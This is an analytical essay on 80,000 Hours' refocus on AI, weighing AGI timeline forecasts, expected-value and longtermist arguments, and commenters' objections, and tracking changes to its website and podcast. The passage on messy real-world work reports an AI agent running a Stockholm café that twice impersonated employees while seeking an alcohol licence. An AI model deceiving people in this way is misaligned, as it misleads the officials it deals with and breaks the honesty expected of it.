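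AI companies' revenue had also grown faster than almost anyone expected, and Anthropic's reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026. Revenue on this scale is good evidence that AI is useful, but its growth is a poor basis for long extrapolations. Wiblin calculated that if Anthropic's recent growth continued, its revenue would match the world economy in early 2028. Todd's more restrained extrapolation uses revenue from frontier AI, which has at least tripled every year and is now about $100 billion. Four more years of that growth would take it to around $10 trillion, which Todd thinks would require something close to AGI, but this still assumes another hundredfold increase.

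Other evidence was weaker than it first appeared. Anthropic reported that Claude was writing 80% of the code the company adopted, and that when researchers had chosen a wrong direction, its Mythos model suggested a better one 64% of the time. But when researchers thought they had chosen well, AI suggested a better one only 20% of the time, and AI systems judged which suggestions were better. Mythos made six months of progress in three, but the old pace then seemed to return. Wiblin attributed the jump to Anthropic having trained an unusually large model earlier than the trend implied.

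METR's results need careful interpretation for similar reasons. By METR's rule of thumb, at the task length where a model succeeds half the time, it always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest, so an employer can't fix every failure by having it try again. The human experts were also new to the code they worked on. Someone who knew it well might finish in as little as a tenth of the time, which would make the AI's achievement look smaller.

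The main evidence against expecting AGI soon came from messy, real-world work. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish officials, but it ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them, and twice impersonated employees while trying to get an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On AA-Briefcase, which sets tasks modelled on a month of office work, the best model met every requirement about 3% of the time. Wiblin said AI had gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure" at such work, and that nobody had a good way to tell whether the gap between its performance on messy and clean tasks was closing.

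Overall, Wiblin's timelines shortened by about a year. Wiblin now considered fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but still saw a real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s. In July, Wiblin was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics, but by October it had solved hundreds of the field's most important open problems.

Todd was also too cautious about mathematics. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models had effectively mastered it by September 2026. This supports Todd's method, since the drivers of progress had at least as much effect as expected. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because answers are easiest to check in mathematics, and even someone who doubted that AI could do messier work could have predicted rapid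 progress there.

Todd's October update for 80,000 Hours also draws on forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. Its forecasters estimate that AI tools have made coders at AI companies about twice as productive, and that if the trend continues, the gain will be twentyfold in 2028. Their modelling suggests this would noticeably speed up AI progress. They expect an "automated coder" between about 2027 and 2030, and AI that beats human experts at almost all mental tasks one to three years later.

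Todd counts these forecasters among those with the best track records. But their dates do not independently confirm 80,000 Hours' view, because Todd builds on their work and they are all reacting to the same events. The Metaculus forecast of November 2033 was made in January 2026, before nearly all of this evidence, so it is a poor guide to what forecasters there think now.

| Date | View from 80,000 Hours or its staff |
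|---|---|
| March 2025 | AGI by 2030 is "plausible" |
| June 2025 | There is "a good chance" it will not arrive by 2030 |
| Early 2026 | AGI is plausible within a decade, and likelier in 2030–2035 than before 2030 |
| July 2026 | Wiblin finds fully automated AI research plausible in 2028 |
| October 2026 | Todd gives 40% to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one that arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else |

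In Todd's fast scenario, AI has transformative effects within the next few years, before growth in computing power slows. Todd's figures assume no major pause in development and are very rough; Todd says they can shift by 25 percentage points from day to day. Taken at face value, they put more weight on the years before about 2030 than on the five or so that follow, the reverse of the footnote from early 2026. The milestones aren't identical, and Todd was giving a personal estimate. But if the rest of the staff have moved in the same direction, the wording they softened in early 2026 now understates what they believe.

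### What would count as being wrong?

If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, that alone will be fairly weak evidence against Todd's view. He gives AGI by 2030 roughly a 40% chance and thinks anyone who puts it below 10% is clearly overconfident. A sceptic at 10% would see a 90% chance of no AGI by then, compared with Todd's 60%, so its absence would favour the sceptic by only three to two. An observer who had trusted them equally would end up 60% confident in the sceptic's view. If AGI did arrive by 2030, the same observer would be 80% confident in Todd's. Moving the date to "within the next decade" makes the claim even harder to test, because the deadline now falls several years after the period in which Todd expects the answer to become clear.

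It would be better to test the steps in the argument, and this could start well before 2030. Todd expects AI to handle month-long technical tasks at 80% reliability in 2028. The argument would be much weaker if that time horizon stalled at a few days while computing power kept growing, if revenue levelled off, or if AI-run shops kept losing money through several more generations of models. Wiblin has said he would regard AI-run shops turning a profit against human competitors as a major sign that full AGI was close.

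In the announcement, 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify the kinds of signs that would show the strategy was going wrong, so that it could react quickly. Its two examples were new information about where AI was heading and about the organization's ability to have an impact.

An anonymous commenter asked when the signs would be ready, whether the staff would publish them for comment, and how likely they thought it was that the decision was wrong. Another commenter, untanglerfish, proposed that 80,000 Hours make a binding promise to return to its broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. Untanglerfish thought this would reassure people in other causes that the change was reversible. Neither commenter received an answer in the thread.

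On the strategy page, the staff still say they are planning to identify the signs, in the same words as in March 2025, and they list none. If they have since made a private list, it could help them notice a mistake, but outsiders couldn't use it to hold them accountable.

One reason to be wary of a binding promise is that benchmarks go out of date quickly, as FrontierMath did, so a threshold that seemed sensible in March 2025 might have been useless by late 2026. Another is that investment might fall because of a recession or a war over Taiwan, neither of which would show that AGI was far off. These are reasons to publish several signs and revise them openly, and the staff have already written most of what such a list would need.

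In the comments, Håkon Harnes asked about the possibility that AI would level off at impressive but clearly non-transformative abilities. Arden Koehler accepted that the organisation's reputation might suffer in that case, and said that slow progress would probably be "worse for our impact, but better for the world". Koehler still expected to feel good about having stated an uncertain view honestly.

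## Does a near AGI justify concentrating on one problem?

Todd's forecast of a 40% chance of AGI by 2030 supports the refocus only when combined with claims about how large the risks are, how many people already work on them and what 80,000 Hours can add. A reader could accept the forecast and still think that 80,000 Hours should have kept writing about malaria and factory farming.

### The argument in steps

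80,000 Hours never set out its reasons as a formal argument, but those in the announcement fit together roughly like this:

1. AGI may arrive soon, possibly by 2030.
2. The risks are very large, and few people work on reducing them.
3. People can influence AGI most easily now, before laws and norms settle.
4. 80,000 Hours can help more people into useful work in time.
5. It has too few writers and researchers to cover both AI and other causes well.

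Therefore, 80,000 Hours should put its new effort into AI.

The case for focusing on AI depends less on short timelines than the debate about them might suggest. The staff already ranked AI first in 2016, though as late as 2020 most of them would have predicted a much later date for AGI. Short timelines add a reason to act now instead of in ten years, provided that people can still influence the outcome and that 80,000 Hours can reach them quickly enough.

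AGI could also arrive soon and turn out to be fairly safe. Zach Groff (zdgroff on the EA Forum) pointed out that timelines had shortened, but that it wasn't obvious whether the case for AGI as an existential risk had become stronger or weaker. There was also some evidence that AI would improve more gradually once it reached human level, which would give people longer to react. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that if the arguments for existential risk from AI weaken, causes such as poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive, however soon AGI arrives.

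The argument depends mostly on its second and fifth premises. In the second, "very large" has to mean that an extra person does more good by working on AI than on malaria or factory farming, so that premise contains the whole comparison between causes, including a view about how much future generations matter. The fifth is needed to get from ranking AI first to concentrating on it, because with unlimited staff 80,000 Hours could rank AI first and still cover everything else properly. The argument is therefore much stronger for articles than for job listings.

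The claim that few people work on the risks has become less true over time. The field has grown from the equivalent of about 100 full-time staff, when Wiblin wrote the early profile, to a few thousand, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*. If doubling the effort still removes the same fraction of the risk, an extra person in a field of 3,000 achieves only a thirtieth of what an extra person achieved in a field of 100. For the case to be as strong as it was, the estimated risk, or the share of it that people can remove, must have grown about thirtyfold. But people are unevenly spread across the field. In its career guide, 80,000 Hours says that about 1,000 work on alignment and control, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend and containing those that don't. For many other risks from AI, it puts the number in the tens,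 so neglect is a much stronger reason to work on those.

The first premise is also in some tension with the fourth, because the sooner AGI comes, the more urgent the work is but the fewer people 80,000 Hours can move into it in time. If AGI is four years away, an official who can change jobs next month may have time to help, while a student who needs a doctorate first probably won't.

Rockwell argued that short timelines make other work more urgent too. If transformative AI is five years away, people who have spent their careers on nuclear risk or pandemics need to do their most effective work now, whether or not they believe in short timelines. And if catastrophe is close, someone should be reducing suffering in the time that remains. Fenwick mostly agreed, and said the new strategy meant only that 80,000 Hours thought its own next efforts would do the most good on AI. This is a claim about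 the effect of a little more effort given what everyone else is already doing, so it doesn't imply that nuclear security matters less than AI overall.

### A worked example

The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that an hour of staff time spent on AI does 10 units of good if AGI comes soon and 1 unit if it doesn't, while an hour spent on other causes does 2 units either way. If the chance of early AGI is p, the expected value of an hour on AI is:

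10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

An hour on AI is worth more than the 2 units from an hour on anything else whenever p is greater than 1 in 9, or about 11%. At Todd's 40%, it is worth 4.6 units, more than twice as much. At 10%, it is worth 1.9, slightly less than an hour on other causes. This is why the staff could rely so heavily on the word "plausible". If AI work does far more good in the world where AGI comes soon, focusing on it can be justified even if that world isn't the most likely one.

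The threshold of 11% comes entirely from the values of 10, 1 and 2, though, and nobody has measured those. Changing one assumption at a time moves it a long way:

| Assumption | Chance of early AGI above which AI wins |
|---|---|
| As above | 11% |
| An hour on AI is worth 100 if AGI comes soon | 1% |
| An hour on AI is worth only 4 if AGI comes soon | 33% |
| An hour on other causes is worth 5 | 44% |
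| AI work backfires 40% of the time, doing as much harm as it would have done good | AI never wins |

Two people who agree about timelines can therefore disagree about the refocus. In the fourth row, even Todd's 40% isn't enough. In the last row, the harm leaves only a fifth of the original value, so AI would only match other problems even if early AGI were certain.

So far the example has assumed that every hour on AI is equally useful, so the best choice is to spend either all of the time on AI or none. In practice, each further hour usually achieves less. Suppose a team has 100 hours, puts the chance of early AGI at 40%, and finds that each hour it spends on AI lowers the value of the next by 0.04 units. The first hour is worth 4.6 units, but after 65 hours the next is worth only 2, the same as an hour on other causes. Under these assumptions, the team does best by spending 65 hours on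 AI and the other 35 elsewhere. It would achieve about 285 units in total, compared with 260 if it spent all 100 hours on AI.

80,000 Hours could reply that it is nowhere near that point, because it doesn't yet cover AI well. Having only one subject may also bring gains. One commenter, calebp, thought that people who hadn't worked at a cause-neutral organisation would underestimate how hard it is to run one whose mission doesn't feel coherent to its own employees. Calebp also expected the refocus to make it easier to hire people who know a lot about AI. Gains like these can outweigh diminishing returns inside a team of about 40. But they don't show that thousands of effective altruists should all work on the same problem, since a movement can divide its effort among specialised organisations.

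### Does the case depend on future generations?

Groff now works full time on AI, is mostly persuaded of longtermism, and shares the staff's best guess that AI is the top problem. Groff's objection was that, from an impartial point of view, ranking AI first seems to require longtermism, perhaps in a fanatical form, and that it would be wise to give some weight to causes that don't require it.

Robi Rahman disagreed that longtermism was necessary, citing the writer Scott Alexander's argument that the chance of you and everyone you know dying is alarming enough without any theory about the distant future. Groff replied that this is a good way to explain the problem, but doesn't show that AI should outrank other causes. Michael Dickens argued that caring about existential risk doesn't require longtermism, but making it the top priority probably does, because in the near term, work against factory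 farming looks much more cost-effective, and the health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell probably do too.

Figures in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, a 2023 paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, whose work Groff cited, allow a rough check. At GiveWell's best estimate of about $3,000 per life, $1 million saves around 333 people. Tarsney also mentions Todd's 2017 estimate that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If the effect is proportional to spending, $1 million would cut the risk by one in ten million. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 800 lives on average, without counting anyone not yet born.

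On these figures, reducing extinction risk does a little over twice as much good as the best health charity. But Todd's estimate is very rough, and if it is three times too optimistic, the health charity does more good. Tarsney also thinks some work for farmed animals is arguably more cost-effective than any near-term work for people. So Dickens seems about right. If only those now alive count, reducing extinction risk is competitive with global health, but probably less cost-effective than animal welfare work for anyone who gives farmed animals much weight.

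Greg Colbourn, who wants a halt to AI development aimed at AGI, thought the near-term case was much stronger than this. He estimated that spending a few billion dollars a year on campaigning for a pause might give everyone an extra year of life, at about $1 per QALY (a quality-adjusted life year, or one year in good health). On Tarsney's figures, the health charities cost about $100 per QALY. But Colbourn's estimate assumes that the campaign succeeds and that AI would otherwise have killed everybody. If each of those has a 10% chance, the cost rises to $100 per QALY, which is no better than the health charities.

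Later in the thread, Colbourn objected to the word "fanatical", saying there is nothing fanatical, or even altruistic, about not wanting to be killed by an AI system soon. Another commenter replied that nobody had denied this, and that the question was whether more work on AI would do more good than more work on animal welfare or global health. Self-interest gives people an excellent reason to want governments to deal with the problem, but it doesn't help an impartial careers adviser decide where the next graduate should work.

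Koehler took a position between these two, and thought the risks were high enough to put first without fanaticism, though this "may require caring some about potential future beings". The same arithmetic shows how much difference that caring can make. Tarsney assumes that life on Earth produces about 6 billion QALYs a year. If people count only the next thousand years, and nothing else would have ended civilisation in that time, reducing the risk by one part in ten million is worth 600,000 QALYs, or 60 times as much as the health charity. Even this very moderate longtermism would be enough to put AI ahead of global health on Todd's estimate.

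### Is it fanatical?

In ethics, fanaticism means letting tiny probabilities of enormous value determine one's choices. An ordinary expected-value calculation multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives beats saving 900 lives for certain. Many people think something is wrong with that result, and Tarsney's paper is about how far longtermism depends on such gambles.

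Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. A public health programme produces 10,000 QALYs, while pandemic research slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. To estimate that increase cautiously, Tarsney supposes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for the whole thousand years, they would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

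The benefit then lasts only until something cancels it. If a later disaster destroys civilisation anyway, it no longer matters that humanity got through the first thousand years. Nor does it matter once another intelligent species would have taken our place. Tarsney gives such events a constant yearly rate, r, which works like a discount rate on the future:

expected value = p ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the change in the chance of survival, v(t) is the value of civilisation's existence in year t, and e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has cancelled the benefit by year t.

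If humanity stays on Earth, v(t) is constant and the total is roughly p × v ÷ r. The research then beats the health programme only if r is below 0.000000012, or about one cancelling event every 80 million years, which is an optimistic assumption. If humanity starts settling other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars it can reach grows with the cube of time, and r only needs to be below 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. Tarsney considers a rate that low plausible but hardly obvious.

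The case for longtermism is shaky so far, but it becomes overwhelming once Tarsney allows for uncertainty. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand of settling the stars, one in a thousand of a civilisation so stable that r is a millionth or less, and one in a million of a future where each star powers vast numbers of happy simulated minds. The research then comes out ahead by a factor of more than a hundred billion. This raises the problem of fanaticism, because nearly all of that advantage comes from a combination of events with one chance in a trillion, and the $1 million itself has only two chances in a hundred trillion of making the difference. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper calls such choices "high-stakes, long-shot gambles".

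Whether the refocus is a gamble of this kind depends mainly on p. Tarsney chose 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to make things hard for longtermism, and calls it almost certainly far too pessimistic. With Todd's figure of one in ten million, the research is worth about six times as much as the health programme, even if humanity never leaves Earth and a cancelling event comes once a century on average. That rate is about the highest Tarsney thinks plausible, and the result doesn't depend on simulated minds.

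One in ten million is a small probability mostly because $1 million is a small part of the total effort. By the same estimate, $100 billion would have a 1% chance of preventing extinction, and few people would call it fanatical to act on that chance. Similarly, a single voter has almost no chance of deciding an election, even though voters together certainly decide it. Anyone who wants to ignore tiny probabilities has to say whether they mean the effect of one person's contribution or of everyone's combined. The combined probability seems at least as relevant for an organisation that tries to move hundreds of people into the same field.

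Tarsney has also worked out a rule for when people may ignore small probabilities. The more uncertain a person is about everything in the world that their choice won't affect, the fewer small probabilities they may ignore. By this rule, Tarsney thinks even someone opposed to fanaticism should probably put existential risk first when it has the higher expected value. But Tarsney calls such cases borderline and says other reasonable estimates might reverse the answer.

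The paper therefore supports Groff's worry but doesn't settle it. Koehler is right that the ranking doesn't depend on fanaticism if extra work on AI changes the odds by anything like Todd's estimate, but Groff is right if the true figure is near Tarsney's lower bound. The two estimates differ by a factor of five million, and neither is based on evidence specifically about AI work.

Groff also cited Rethink Priorities, a research group that asks in *The CURVE Sequence* whether people should maximise expected value at all when choosing between causes. One alternative it considers is contractualism, which starts from what we owe to each individual and counts how many strong moral claims a given amount of money can meet. On this view, a child who will probably die of malaria has a much stronger claim to a bed net than a person who might exist in the year 5000 has to spending that improves their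 prospects by one part in ten million, and billions of such weak claims may not outweigh the strong ones. Rethink Priorities also doubts that maximising expected value reliably puts existential risk first, because so many of the inputs are uncertain. A person can therefore accept every premise about AI and still reject the refocus because of how they think people should choose between causes.

### Should a central organisation spread its effort?

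Uncertainty of this kind was one of Groff's reasons for thinking that central EA organisations shouldn't focus entirely on a single cause. Another was that existential risk isn't the top cause of most people who identify as effective altruists, and about 30% of them say they wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on the cause they put first. Groff also trusted a rule of thumb against committing everything to one issue. In its own profile of factory farming, 80,000 Hours says the practice may be humanity's greatest current moral mistake, and an organisation that influences a whole movement could do damage by seeming to forget that.

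Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink, but hoped to reach new people, such as older readers who respond more to urgency. Koehler argued that a smaller audience working on the right problem could still have more impact, because careers differ so much in how much good they do, and also hoped that people in EA would keep working on a variety of issues. 80,000 Hours had put more weight on existential risk than the rest of the movement for years, and other organisations had continued to support other causes.

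Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours from the Centre for Effective Altruism, wanted organisations to act on what they believe. Messinger argued that if the staff now thought AI was the biggest thing happening, they would be failing their audience by not making that clear. But Messinger also said the decision could be a mistake. It might put off part of the audience, the staff might have misjudged the size of the risk, or they might be "eating the seed corn" by using up the movement's future supply of people and ideas. Messinger conceded that the announcement alone didn't fully make the case.

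This disagreement rests on the question of how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. One approach is to treat moral uncertainty like any other kind and maximise expected value across theories. Tarsney points out that longtermist theories will then tend to outweigh the rest, even for someone who thinks they are probably false, because they imply much higher stakes. Another approach is to give each plausible theory a share of the resources. Groff's proposal to "give some weight" to other causes fits the second approach much better than the first, and philosophers disagree about which to use.

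Even under the second approach, the movement as a whole should divide its resources, and one organisation can specialise if others cover the rest. A commenter called Larks made the related point that 80,000 Hours has never covered opera or beach clean-ups, so it has always chosen among causes. That addresses the charge of inconsistency but not Groff's concern about central organisations. If the organisation that most newcomers encounter first specialises, the movement's effort may become less diverse than anybody intended.

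### Can anyone tell which work helps?

All of these calculations assume that work meant to make AI go better does so on average. Maxtandy doubted this, arguing that if AGI transforms the world quickly, actions will have so many unexpected side effects that their results are "basically chaotic". Maxtandy expected thinkers to produce interesting ideas about AGI in the abstract, and leaders to turn these into practical advice that was wrong on the points that mattered. People looking for guidance would then choose between opposite recommendations based on convenience, cost and reputation.

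Fenwick replied that communicating the main issues to people who might be able to help is better in expectation than staying silent, even though any particular effort could backfire. The staff don't have all the answers, but they have thought about which problems are most pressing and what might be done about them.

Tarsney reports a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead, though it stayed significantly above it. This is more discouraging for someone planning for the year 3000 than for someone trying to improve a safety law in 2027. Chaos alone also doesn't favour other causes in the way Maxtandy suggested. If nobody can foresee how a rapid transition to AGI will turn out, nobody can foresee the long-run effects of saving lives from malaria either. But malaria work does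 have a benefit that people can see and count within a year. The objection is strongest as an argument for preferring near-term results, and it is most damaging to AI work whose benefits will come only after AGI has arrived.

Maxtandy still thought some actions were probably good, such as preventing any single individual from controlling AGI. Another was making moral progress on familiar causes first, since AI might copy our values or learn from data that reflects them. Fenwick was unconvinced by the second idea, arguing that even halving malaria deaths next year wouldn't noticeably improve the odds that AI has good values, and that people who want AI to have good values should work on that directly. This seems right about malaria, where nearly all of the benefit goes to the people saved, but less clearly right about animals. If campaigners persuade more people that animal suffering matters,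 that may well change the people and data that shape AI systems.

Maxtandy worried more about animals. If humans keep control of a superhuman AI and still want meat from real animals, hundreds of trillions of animals could suffer, even if cheap cultured meat is available. Maxtandy thought civilisation today probably contains more bad than good once farmed animals are counted, so spreading it across the galaxy might be worse than extinction. In that case, reducing the risk of extinction may make the future worse.

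The arithmetic above does not account for this objection, because Tarsney assumes that animals' total welfare will be about the same whether or not civilisation survives. Tarsney acknowledges that one could argue for a correction in either direction. A large enough negative correction would reverse the sign of the whole calculation, and a bigger future would then be worse.

Fenwick sympathised, because the staff's worries about harmful values cover this case, but had no settled view on how likely such outcomes were or how much anyone could do about them. In September 2026, the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed two related subjects as "emerging priorities": the moral status of digital minds and "s-risks" (risks of suffering on an enormous scale).

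A person who shares Maxtandy's fear has good reason to object to work that only prevents extinction, but much less reason to object to work on AI in general, because the values that guide advanced AI could determine how trillions of animals live. For them, the best use of 80,000 Hours' time might be helping people who care about animals to influence AI. The refocus allows for that, but it's unclear how much of it the staff will do.

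### Should the aim be to stop AGI?

Two commenters agreed with 80,000 Hours' focus on AGI but not with its goal of helping the transition go well. Colbourn asked whether the staff had seriously considered that a safe transition might be impossible, and wanted a significant share of everyone's resources to go towards a well-enforced global treaty against building AGI. Geoffrey Miller said a good outcome would require researchers to solve alignment, governments to agree on safety treaties and enforce them in time, and our children to survive and flourish in the world that followed. Miller had seen no principled argument that any of the three was achievable, and thought there might be no safe way to develop AGI for centuries. In that case, Miller argued, talk of helping the transition "go well" would give false comfort to developers, politicians and the public.

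Bowerman agreed that more time would be very useful, other things being equal, but doubted that anyone could achieve a really effective pause. Bowerman also put the chance of catastrophe lower than Colbourn did. Koehler thought that solving alignment wasn't that unlikely, though far from guaranteed, and that global treaties probably weren't essential, even if other kinds of governance were. Koehler was doubtful about a worldwide halt because the technology is so commercially attractive.

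These two disagreements reinforce each other, so careful people can reach very different conclusions about campaigning for a lasting halt. Suppose a halt would remove all the risk. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, it would raise the chance of survival by 90 percentage points, so even a small chance of achieving it justifies a large effort. For someone at 10%, the gain is at most 10 points. If that second person also thinks a halt is only a third as likely to succeed, they will value campaigning for one less than a twenty-fifth as much as the first person does.

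Neither side gave much support for its estimates in the thread, however. Colbourn complained that most people in EA put the chance of catastrophe between 1% and 20% because they assume things turn out fine by default, and that nobody had properly justified this. Colbourn also argued that even if researchers solve alignment well enough to keep people alive, people might gradually lose influence to AI systems. Bowerman said there wasn't time to discuss the pros and cons of a pause. That is understandable in a comment but less satisfactory as a basis for strategy, because the choice between slowing AGI down and preparing for it affects which jobs are worth recommending.

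In practice, 80,000 Hours has left room for both. Koehler counted research on a pause as in scope, and 80,000 Hours listed AI safety advocacy among its AI-focused career paths by September 2026. Some work also helps with either goal. An expert who can verify how much computing power a company is using could help enforce a global halt or a much milder safety law. The two goals conflict most over jobs at the companies building AGI, which Miller thought had absorbed many well-meaning people without slowing down at all.

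## What changed in its articles, podcast and videos?

Under the plans that Bowerman posted for each programme on 4 April 2025, the website and podcast, which had continued to cover the widest range of problems, would change the most. The web team would stop writing new articles unrelated to AI safety, and the podcast team would roughly double its share of episodes about AI. The video team had only just formed, so it had no existing work on other subjects to drop.

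The teams have mostly done what they planned. They still publish new work on pandemics and nuclear weapons, but it is usually about how AI affects them. Global health and farmed animals have weaker links to AI and seem to have lost the most coverage.

### The website

Koehler wrote in a comment under 80,000 Hours' announcement that the old site claimed to give people the key information they needed for a high-impact career, but didn't properly convey that AGI might come soon or that AI poses several kinds of risk.

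By mid-2025, according to 80,000 Hours' review, the web team had added a section on AI and substantially updated its article on AI systems that seek power. It had also published profiles of three other risks: AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to take control; catastrophic misuse, which includes using AI to make biological weapons; and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over their societies, without a coup, as AI takes over more of the work and decisions.

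The team revised its list of the world's most pressing problems at the same time. It added the new profiles, merged related entries, and removed "meta" problems, whose solution would help with all the others. It also reordered the list to match the current views of researchers who study global catastrophic risks. It makes sense to ask these researchers whether engineered pandemics are worse than nuclear war, but they are less useful for comparing either with factory farming, since most of them chose their field partly because they already thought catastrophes mattered more.

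In September 2026, the menu on 80,000 Hours' website still listed seven "core problems". Two of them, loss of control and extreme power concentration, are mainly about AI. The other five are engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. A newcomer could easily conclude from this list that 80,000 Hours was still a general adviser.

The careers menu, by contrast, starts with nine AI-focused paths, from AI hardware to grantmaking, and then lists eight "other top paths" such as journalism, nuclear security and earning to give. None of the 17 is specifically for people who want to work on factory farming or global health. "AI careers" also has its own tab beside the career guide, much like the second route through the site that Bowerman had suggested for visitors already interested in AI. Keeping an old profile in a menu takes almost no work, so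 the list of careers is probably the better guide to where the staff are putting their effort.

Some older subjects have returned in a new form. Improving institutional decision-making was one of the organisation's priority problems in 2020, and in 2026 the site has a profile by Qureshi on using AI to improve society's decisions. Among recent articles, a March 2026 review of careers in US electoral politics is about the furthest from AI. The staff justified it by saying that whoever holds power in the American government affects many of the most pressing problems, including catastrophic risks from AI. That meets the test of helping AI go better, but an article on almost any route into government would meet it too.

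The staff dropped other subjects because they had too few writers, but that shortage has since eased. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, published in early March 2026, the web team had hired three writer-researchers and a content associate. More writers won't necessarily lead to new articles on subjects such as malaria, though, because the team could keep growing for years and still have more to write about AI.

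Visits to the website grew from about 3.5 million in 2020 to 6.6 million in 2024, then fell in 2025. 80,000 Hours attributes the fall mainly to its marketing team, which spent less on attracting newsletter subscribers. This is plausible, since advertisements had brought in many of the site's visitors. But the site changed its subject in the same year, so we can't tell from the fall in traffic whether readers disliked the new focus.

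Some of the recent writing is closer to campaigning than to careers advice. The first three projects in Wiblin's newsletter article of November 2026 are telling friends and colleagues about your worries, posting about them on social media, and contacting elected representatives. Wiblin argued that the American government could stop a race towards superintelligence with little difficulty if this were its top priority, because only a few thousand people have the expertise and the machines they need come from a handful of factories. He also argued that a treaty with China to develop the technology carefully would be much easier to reach if both governments thought the race was too dangerous.

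Careful development under government control would stop short of a worldwide halt, which Koehler had thought unrealistic in 2025. But Wiblin was plainly more hopeful about what public pressure could achieve.

### Did the podcast reach its target?

Staff member Rodriguez said that only about 12 of the podcast's 38 main-feed episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, or just under a third. Bowerman, a colleague, said the share was about 40% over the previous two years. If both figures are right and the show released episodes at a steady rate, nearly half of the earlier year's episodes focused on AI. That would mean the podcast was moving away from AI shortly before the staff decided to concentrate on it.

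The review gives a third figure, 45 interviews on the main feed in 2024. The staff probably used different rules for what counts as an episode. If only the same 12 were about AI, the share would be 27%. The new target of about 80% was at least double the share on any of these baselines.

Rodriguez applied the target to a two-year period, and 80,000 Hours' public episode list can be used to check part of it. The team put 23 items on the main feed from 27 January to 11 June 2026, and 19 of them were about AI. This count treats each item as one episode and classes it as AI if its title or description is mainly about AI or its effects.

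Two of the 19 could be classified either way. One is an interview with Todd about updating career advice for "the strangest time in history". The other pairs a defence of Anthropic with a piece on leaked documents from Meta. The company estimated that it earned about $16 billion a year from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Wiblin presented the leak as evidence about whether governments can trust technology companies to regulate themselves, which is also an important question for AI.

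| What is counted, 27 January to 11 June 2026 | About AI | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items on the main feed | 19 | 23 | 83% |
| All items, with the two mixed ones classed as not AI | 17 | 23 | 74% |
| New interviews lasting at least an hour | 11 | 12 | 92% |
| Running time | 33 hours | 41 hours | 79% |

So in these months the team hit its target almost exactly, but the target doesn't measure whether the remaining fifth is new. One of the four items on other subjects was a re-release of an old interview about why evolution left people vulnerable to depression. Another was a four-hour programme with 17 experts on global health, probably compiled from past interviews. A third was a 28-minute episode with Todd on what makes a dream job.

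That leaves one new long interview in four and a half months on a subject other than AI. In it, Samuel Charap, a Russia specialist at the research organisation RAND, argued that a badly designed ceasefire in Ukraine could leave Europe open to a wider war.

Guests still discussed other causes when they involved AI. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considered whether AI could find nuclear submarines or missile launchers hidden in tunnels. They thought AI probably wouldn't end nuclear deterrence but could start arms races and leave leaders with dangerously little time to respond. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity, described a test of practical laboratory knowledge in which AI models scored 45% and leading virologists scored 22%, even on questions in their own specialities.

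These interviews had plenty for listeners who work on nuclear risk or pandemics, but much less for those who work on malaria or farmed animals. The closest thing to a new interview about animals was with Robert Long, who compared AI systems with farmed animals and whose organisation studies whether such systems could be conscious.

80,000 Hours also changed how it describes the podcast. In March 2026, it was still promising in-depth conversations about "the world's most pressing problems". By April, it was offering "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else". It still describes the website generally, as a source of advice on careers that do good. The podcast's new description gives a more accurate idea of what listeners will find, but it will probably put off people who don't already care about AI.

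### What did listeners want instead?

The day after the announcement, a commenter called Forumite predicted that an AI-only podcast would be "close to disastrous" for other causes. Forumite gave the example of an interview with Meghan Barrett about insects, which seemed to have drawn a lot of interest to a very neglected subject. Forumite argued that people who took up insect welfare after hearing it probably wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety, so dropping such episodes would lose their work on insects without adding much to AI safety. Forumite suggested letting other groups make episodes for the same feed and allowing 80,000 Hours to reject any that weren't good enough.

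Rodriguez did not take up that suggestion. She had loved covering invertebrate welfare, global health and wild animal suffering, and was very sad to be doing less of it. But she thought 12 AI episodes in a year didn't match how urgent the staff believed the problem was. Forumite was "incredibly relieved" that other subjects wouldn't disappear.

Forumite's point about insects applies well to listeners but less well to the hosts, who have to prepare for every interview and can't prepare for two at once. The idea of having other groups make episodes deserved a fuller answer than it got. It would have spared the hosts most of that work, though somebody at 80,000 Hours would still have had to check the episodes.

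A commenter called JWS didn't much mind the narrower subject but wanted to hear from more people who disagreed with 80,000 Hours about it. JWS remembered few guests who had disputed the staff's view that AGI was near, rather than criticised details. JWS thought outsiders might see the refocus as "surprising and suspicious convergence" unless the team showed that it understood the opposing case, and suggested nine possible guests, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning.

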